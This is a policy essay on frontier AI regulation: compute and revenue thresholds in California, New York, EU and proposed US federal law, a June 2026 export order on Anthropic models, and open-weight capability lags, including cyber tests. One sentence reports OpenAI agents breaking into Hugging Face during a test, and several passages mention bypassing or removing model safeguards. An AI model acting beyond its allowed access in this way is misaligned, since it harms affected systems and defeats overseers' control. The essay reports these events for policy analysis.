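# Frontier AI developers as a regulatory chokepoint, and how long it can last

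## What does it mean to call a few AI developers a regulatory chokepoint?

A regulatory chokepoint is a small group of actors through whom an activity must pass, so that rules on them govern the whole activity. In AI policy, the phrase refers to frontier developers, the few companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. Many AI laws and bills place their main duties on these companies. A typical duty is to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Lawmakers who take this approach assume that such capabilities appear first at a few companies and stay there long enough for the rules to matter.

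### Models, weights and training compute

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs through a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. The finished weights capture what the model has learned and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, define how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

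Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. Laws usually measure a model's scale by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

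Using a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one. Whether they can do so depends partly on how the developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. It can refuse requests, watch for abuse, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model privately and retrain it for their own purposes, which greatly benefits researchers and smaller firms. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

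### Rules on developers and rules on users

A rule on users governs what people do with a model. An employer that screens job applicants with AI might have to check the results for discrimination, whichever company built the model. A rule on developers applies earlier, often before anyone knows who the users will be.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare who bears the burden of use-based and model-based rules. Use-based rules leave developers free to experiment and put the compliance costs on businesses that adopt AI, though developers lose some sales as a result. Model-based rules put the costs on developers and leave users freer. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, was a model-based bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third design, in which a company's size, measured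 for instance by its annual spending on AI research, triggers the duties.

Their reason is that training compute is a weak proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it had been trained to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a similar problem with frontier rules in several jurisdictions. Those rules treated the scale of pre-training as a bottleneck useful for monitoring and exclusion, while companies were finding other ways to make models more capable. This is mostly a problem with how a statute identifies the right firms. There were still few of them, with Ball and Ramakrishnan counting five to ten in the United States. But if scale stops being the bottleneck, smaller firms may be able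 to join them.

### The 2023 case for regulating the frontier

The best-known early argument for regulating frontier developers is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They focused on broadly capable models that could threaten public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. They argued that three problems set these models apart from most other software.

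Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, turned out to improve its answers markedly. A developer can therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it.

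Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Users keep finding prompts that get around them, and the same skill, such as fluent copywriting, can help a company with its internal communications or help a propagandist.

The third problem is proliferation. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years, even when the original developer kept its weights private. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a stronger language model. Other developers took about two years to match AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training a smaller model on the outputs of an OpenAI model, although later work suggested that models trained this way are less capable than the original. Anderljung and colleagues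 warn that their examples may not be typical.

Together these problems explain why Anderljung and colleagues thought rules on users would miss the worst cases. A regulator can supervise hospitals and power companies, but if nobody knows what a model can do, nobody knows which users to supervise, and criminals and hostile states are the least likely to comply. So the researchers wanted governments to act during development as well as after release. They proposed processes for setting safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, the strictest of which would require developers to have a licence to deploy or even train a model. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

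They acknowledged that the plan partly assumes highly capable models will go on requiring large resources. If those resources came within reach of "millions of actors rather than a handful", they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against harm. Proliferation is therefore a reason to regulate developers early, because afterwards there may be nobody to hold to account, but it also eventually ends developers' special position. The argument still works if regulators and developers can do something useful before then.

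The small number of developers also matters for a more practical reason. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) examines a form of regulation borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or company board uses it to decide whether to go ahead. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the developer has to show that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. It might argue, using test results and expert reviews, that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require.

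Safety cases give developers more freedom than a fixed list of required tests, which may soon go out of date, but each case needs its own expert review. Buhl and colleagues therefore list "few covered developers" among six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules. With few developers, the compliance burden falls on only a few companies, the regulator spends less, and reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough. Buhl and colleagues thought this condition probably held in 2024 but were unsure whether it would last. A larger field would make safety cases more expensive and reviews probably shallower, but other conditions, such as the difficulty of writing good rules for a fast-changing technology, could still favour safety cases.

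### Four conditions

For a few developers to serve as a chokepoint for a dangerous capability, four things have to be true at once:

- Priority: the capability appears first at a few firms.
- Exclusivity: other developers cannot soon build a model that has it.
- Reach: the firms lie within the regulator's legal power.
- Leverage: duties on the developer still affect how people use the model.

Each can fail on its own, and each failure calls for a different response.

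Frontier developers may not be the first to build every dangerous capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but make an exception for specialised biology. By their figures, AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone design a bioweapon. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, states that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. A government could completely control every frontier developer and still miss such a tool. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out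 of their proposal. They thought more targeted rules would suit those models better, since liability is easier to establish when a developer sets out to build something dangerous.

GPT-3 was harmless, but it shows how a developer could lose exclusivity over a dangerous capability. OpenAI, an American company, developed the model first and kept the weights private, so a US rule could have governed how customers used it. Training it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, according to Pilz and colleagues, a company called Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. From then on, a rule on OpenAI alone would have governed only one source of the capability. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in only a few months, so the gap between leaders and followers may have narrowed since then.

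If one of the few firms able to build a dangerous model is abroad, it is beyond a domestic regulator's direct reach. The regulator cannot order it to run a test, even if nobody has copied the model and the firm closely controls how customers use it. Governments do have indirect tools. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the US Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have barred American companies from accessing the labs' models without a licence. Such a measure restricts American customers but gives the US government no say in how a lab tests its models or whom it serves elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, since foreign companies want access to the market. This gives companies that sell a service a real incentive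 to comply, but the incentive is weaker for labs that give their weights away.

Regulators most clearly lose leverage over a model when its developer publishes the weights. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid to train such a model could run it themselves. US law still applied to Meta, but the company could no longer monitor those users or cut off their access. A duty to test the model before release could still have changed Meta's decision to publish, but a duty to supervise its use afterwards would have had almost no effect. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and misuses it. Developers can also lose control of weights against their will. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several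 websites.

### Holding the frontier and holding a capability

People who argue about whether the chokepoint will last often conflate the claim that a few firms will always have the best models with the claim that a few firms will always be the only ones with a particular dangerous capability. A few firms could stay ahead indefinitely while every capability they pioneer spreads to others.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a very large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. Each spends a constant amount on training, and a model acquires "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. As chips and training methods improve, the same money buys a better model, so the large investor reaches X first. Further improvements allow the mid-sized company and then the individual to reach it too. Meanwhile, the large investor has used the same improvements to build a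 still better model, perhaps with a new dangerous capability that nobody else has.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this into a mathematical result. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer has effective training compute C, a quantity that rises with spending, better chips and better methods. A developer on a fixed budget benefits only from the chips and methods, so its effective compute after t years is a^t C₀. A frontier developer also keeps raising its spending and has b^t C₀, where b > a > 1. Its lead is

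P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀).

If P has a ceiling, the lead eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the same limit. Otherwise, the lead generally persists unless P grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows very slowly.

Whether a follower catches up with the leader depends on the measure. A model's success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100%, so the follower eventually catches up. The length of the longest task a model can complete has no such limit, so the leader can stay ahead on that measure. In chess, the strongest engines may keep improving with more computing power, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the difference between engines no longer matters to anyone who only wants to beat a human.

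Some dangerous capabilities are like beating the world chess champion, in that improvement past a certain point matters little. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a more capable model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many developers with small budgets may eventually reach capabilities of this sort. Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or how fast an attacker can adapt to an active defender. For these, the leading developers may keep an advantage that defenders might be able to use.

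The result concerns the long run and gives no dates. A lead can grow for years before it disappears, and followers catch up more slowly if the leading firms keep their best methods secret. The result also leaves open whether the spread of a capability helps attackers more than defenders.

The two claims support different kinds of regulation. If the aim is to find new dangers early, it may be enough that the same few firms stay in front, because those are the firms regulators should watch. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided those risks come from the most capable models. Preventing one specific harm is harder, because regulators can do so through these firms only until the capability behind it spreads. A definition of "frontier" that moves with the technology can hide this difference. *Frontier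 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed compute threshold, and its boundary shifts as the technology progresses. Under a law written that way, a model could fall out of coverage because better ones had overtaken it, even though it was still as dangerous as when it was released.

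## Which developers do current laws and bills cover?

Most legislators use training compute to decide which developers owe special duties, and American legislators then use company size to decide how heavy those duties are. California, New York and the main federal bill all set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union presumes the duties apply above 10^25. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, describes broad agreement on the outlines of frontier regulation but disagreement on definitions and scope. Such details have often held up legislation, and here they determine whether the law covers several well-known models.

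### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute, so the duties can begin before a training run ends.

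Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The statute's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under the act if they ignore their duties.

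New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

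### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of the provider's revenue. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

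The 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, so the Commission can depart from it in either direction. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, its size and how many businesses use it. A developer that publishes its weights under an open licence is exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk.

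A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out how much compute went into it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24.

That threshold is high. Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. To become a provider, a company would have to use about 1.3×10^25 operations to retrain it, more than many developers use to train a whole model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first.

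The American definitions have no equivalent rule. California's depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a firm would not become a frontier developer by lightly retraining a downloaded frontier model.

### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute yet imposes a comparable set of duties. The leading proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Both sums cover the preceding 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of every month.

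A frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. It must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A large frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework, have an independent auditor check every year whether it follows that framework, and keep a current registration with the Commerce Department. It must also summarise the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with the department.

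A very large frontier developer is one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough. That organisation reports at least every six months.

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. The bill partly adopts the entity-based design that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but it still uses a compute threshold to determine which companies it covers at all. A company that spent $20 billion on models that each used slightly less than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill.

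The bill would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the scheme. That official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them by regulation, but could not lower them. If better methods let someone build a dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law before the duties could apply. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. In California, a state department will make yearly recommendations on the definitions, starting by January 2027, but the legislature will decide whether to change them.

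U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws this clause targets. If the clause displaced those laws, some companies would change tier. A firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years is a large developer in California but would be an ordinary frontier developer under the federal bill. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending would move from the ordinary tier to the large one.

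None of this is law. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and in early September it was still listed as pending in Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September 17, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). The tiers described above come from the July text and could change.

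### What counts towards the total, and who does the counting

In the US, the definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add compute from the original training run to compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This prevents a developer from avoiding coverage by stopping the first run just under the threshold and continuing training afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones, matters more each year because companies rely on it to improve reasoning.

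The European total is broader. Under the AI Act's recitals, it includes all computing meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data, so two developers doing the same work could reasonably disagree about whether to count the computing used to generate it.

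Developers make the estimate themselves. The Commission's guidelines allow two methods and ask for a result accurate to within about 30%. One method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice. The other starts from the model. For a transformer, the usual design for language models, the approximation is

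C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in roughly four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (3.2×10^10) × (3×10^13), or about 5.8×10^24 floating-point operations. This figure covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning would add to it, but outsiders usually know much less about how much of that a developer did.

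The FRONTIER Act's definitions include no method for estimating compute, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to write regulations on measuring it. The bill's auditors would examine only companies that already count as large frontier developers, so no outsider would routinely check the arithmetic of a developer that concludes it used 9×10^25 operations.

### Named models against the lines

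The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and labels each with a confidence level. The table compares four of these estimates, and Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, with the legal thresholds. The American column applies to SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | American line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
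| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, open-weight | 4.2×10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, open-weight | 5.8×10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, open-weight | 3.8×10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, closed | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | xAI, closed | 5×10^26 (speculative) | Above | Above |

Only Grok 4 is above the American compute threshold. The two Chinese models are below both thresholds, and Moonshot would have needed about 17 times as much compute for SB 53 to cover Kimi K2.5. Neither model is weak, despite the low compute. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, and if Epoch's estimates are right, V3.2 used roughly a sixteenth of the compute. DeepSeek was assessing its own model, and the compute figure for GPT-5 is uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would be a problem for a law that uses compute to identify the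 most capable models.

Epoch labels an estimate "speculative" when it could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction. GPT-5 could therefore be on either side of both thresholds, and Grok 4 could be below the American one. The estimates for the Chinese models are firmer because their developers published the parameter and token counts. Outsiders are therefore best able to check the models that the American laws do not cover. The leading American companies generally keep their flagship models' training compute secret, which is why the closed models of 2026 are missing from the table. Newer Chinese models may also have used more compute than the two in the table.

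A developer can be covered even if some of its models fall below the compute threshold. OpenAI is a frontier developer if it has ever trained, or started to train, any model with more than 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, and SB 53's risk framework also has to cover only frontier models. If Epoch's central estimate is right, GPT-5 was outside both duties when SB 53 took effect, even though it had been OpenAI's flagship a few months before. Epoch has argued that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its predecessor, because it put more of its effort into post-training. o1-mini posed the same difficulty for SB 1047, but it was not OpenAI's main product.

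In Europe, all three American models are above the presumption threshold. The Commission could still designate the two Chinese models on other grounds, but it would have to make a case for each.

### What the revenue tests do

Legislators use revenue tests to spare small companies the cost of compliance. A firm with $5 million in sales cannot easily pay for an annual audit, and a heavy burden on newcomers would protect incumbents. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up could raise $10 billion, spend it on training and sell nothing. California would not class it as a large developer, however capable its model was. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fail the $50 million revenue test and stay in the lowest tier, even though it had spent ten times what the next tier requires.

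If such a company had no customers, it could use a very capable model internally for years and have little to report under either scheme unless something went wrong. Developers must report on a new model only when they deploy it, and only large developers must submit regular summaries of internal risk.

California's test also lags, because it uses sales from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rose sharply in February 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation would cover such a company sooner, though the company would then have 90 days to meet most of the new duties.

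Rules on affiliates stop a laboratory inside a large group from claiming to be small on the basis of its own accounts. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, for example, so X's advertising revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The federal bill, however, defines an affiliate as an entity connected to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that controls a laboratory directly, which is presumably a drafting error.

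The laws and bills do not exempt foreign developers. Their revenue tests are not limited to sales in California, New York or the United States, so a Chinese conglomerate such as Alibaba would count as a large developer under any of them if it trained a frontier model. An independent laboratory that gives its weights away can stay below the revenue thresholds even if its model is used all over the world, because it earns nothing from people who run the model on their own computers. The revenue tests do not affect DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, because their compute already excludes them. It is also unclear whether an American regulator could enforce any of these duties on a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

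### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

The strongest action the US government has taken against a frontier model in 2026 used none of these thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*).

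The Commerce Department issued the order after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. However, Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the company withdrawing the models altogether, although the order concerned foreign access. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to establish every user's nationality.

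The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days.

With a single directive to one firm, Anthropic, the government cut off access to two leading models within about a day, without having to identify any of their users. It could do this because Anthropic is American and had kept the models' weights on servers it controlled.

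One drawback of the speed was that American customers, whom the order did not concern, also lost access. The directive also named only one company's models, so it could not have stopped another developer from offering the same abilities. That may not matter much over 18 days, since few rivals could have caught up in that time. The effectiveness of a longer ban would have depended on how far behind they were.

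The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the directive, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power with more procedural safeguards. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary describes a provisional order that expires after 45 days and a final order that expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order is issued. It could also demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

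The emergency power would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear from the summary whether Commerce could still issue an export directive like June's by citing national security. The power would cover only models above 10^26 operations, so officials could not use it against a model like Kimi K2.5, even if that model proved dangerous.

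## How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary with which skills researchers test and how they measure the lag, and there is no good estimate for biology. A rule on closed-model companies can cover everyone who has a capability for about as long as the lag lasts, because after that people can download an open-weight model that has it.

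### Calculating a lag

A capability lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. To calculate one, a researcher scores the open-weight model on a test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtracts the dates.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

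The lag grows by one day for each day without a better open-weight model, then falls when one is released. Suppose a new open-weight leader appeared every 60 days and was always 64 days behind at release. The lag would range from 64 to 124 days and average 94. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release, even for the same models.

The two figures also measure different things. The 64 days is the completed interval between a closed model first reaching a score of 337 and an open-weight model doing so. The 93 days is how long before December 3 closed models had first reached the level of the best open-weight model available for download that day.

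Even the 64 days applies only to Kimi's top score. Let C(s) be the date on which a closed model first reached score s, and O(s) the date on which an open-weight model did. The lag at that score is

L(s) = O(s) − C(s).

A new open-weight leader passes many scores on the same day, so O(s) is the same for all of them, but closed models passed the lower ones earlier. For example, Claude Fable 5 reached 323 on June 9. If no open-weight model reached that score before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag at 323 was 148 days. A method that uses only each new model's top score therefore measures the shortest of these lags.

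By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. A Chinese company therefore has the shortest current lag, and American regulators may not be able to reach it.

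### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks so that models can still be compared after the newest ones get nearly perfect scores on older tests. The lag varied a lot and sometimes vanished. Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

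Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026. This may not be a real increase, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and the method changed. The earlier estimate averaged over scores, while the later one averaged over days and so included the waiting time between open-weight releases.

Both estimates also use a lenient standard for catching up. Epoch treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the difference is not statistically significant. In the 2026 version, the open-weight model has to come out ahead in only 5% of resamples of the benchmark results. If Epoch required a higher central score instead, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

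*How far behind are open models* (2026) measures the lag separately on 17 benchmarks. It divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 lags. The current lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

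The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports longer lags than Epoch. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

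People also disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They find that in each era, open-weight developers took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. *How far behind are open models*, however, found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

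The choice of test explains at least part of this. Cloutier and colleagues judge that an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, on benchmarks that included competition mathematics. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months. The halving pattern also rests on only three eras and a few hand-picked models, so I would not extrapolate from it.

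### Cyber capability

General scores can mislead a regulator who cares about one dangerous skill. Hacking is the best-measured dangerous skill, largely because government institutes run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

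The second test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack is a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. Together the two tests showed a lag of four to seven months. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

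AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to carry out the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan.

CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, which again makes the lag four months. In October 2026, Lee and Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Because the tests were different, the larger figure does not mean the lag had grown since July.

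The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it does show how far K3 was from the leaders:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
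| ExploitBench, tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known vulnerability in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder's article on the evaluation, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, reports the overall score for the US models and the zero for GLM-5.2.

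Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The test network had no defenders to respond to alarms, though real networks may have them.

Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the results show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from those closed models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

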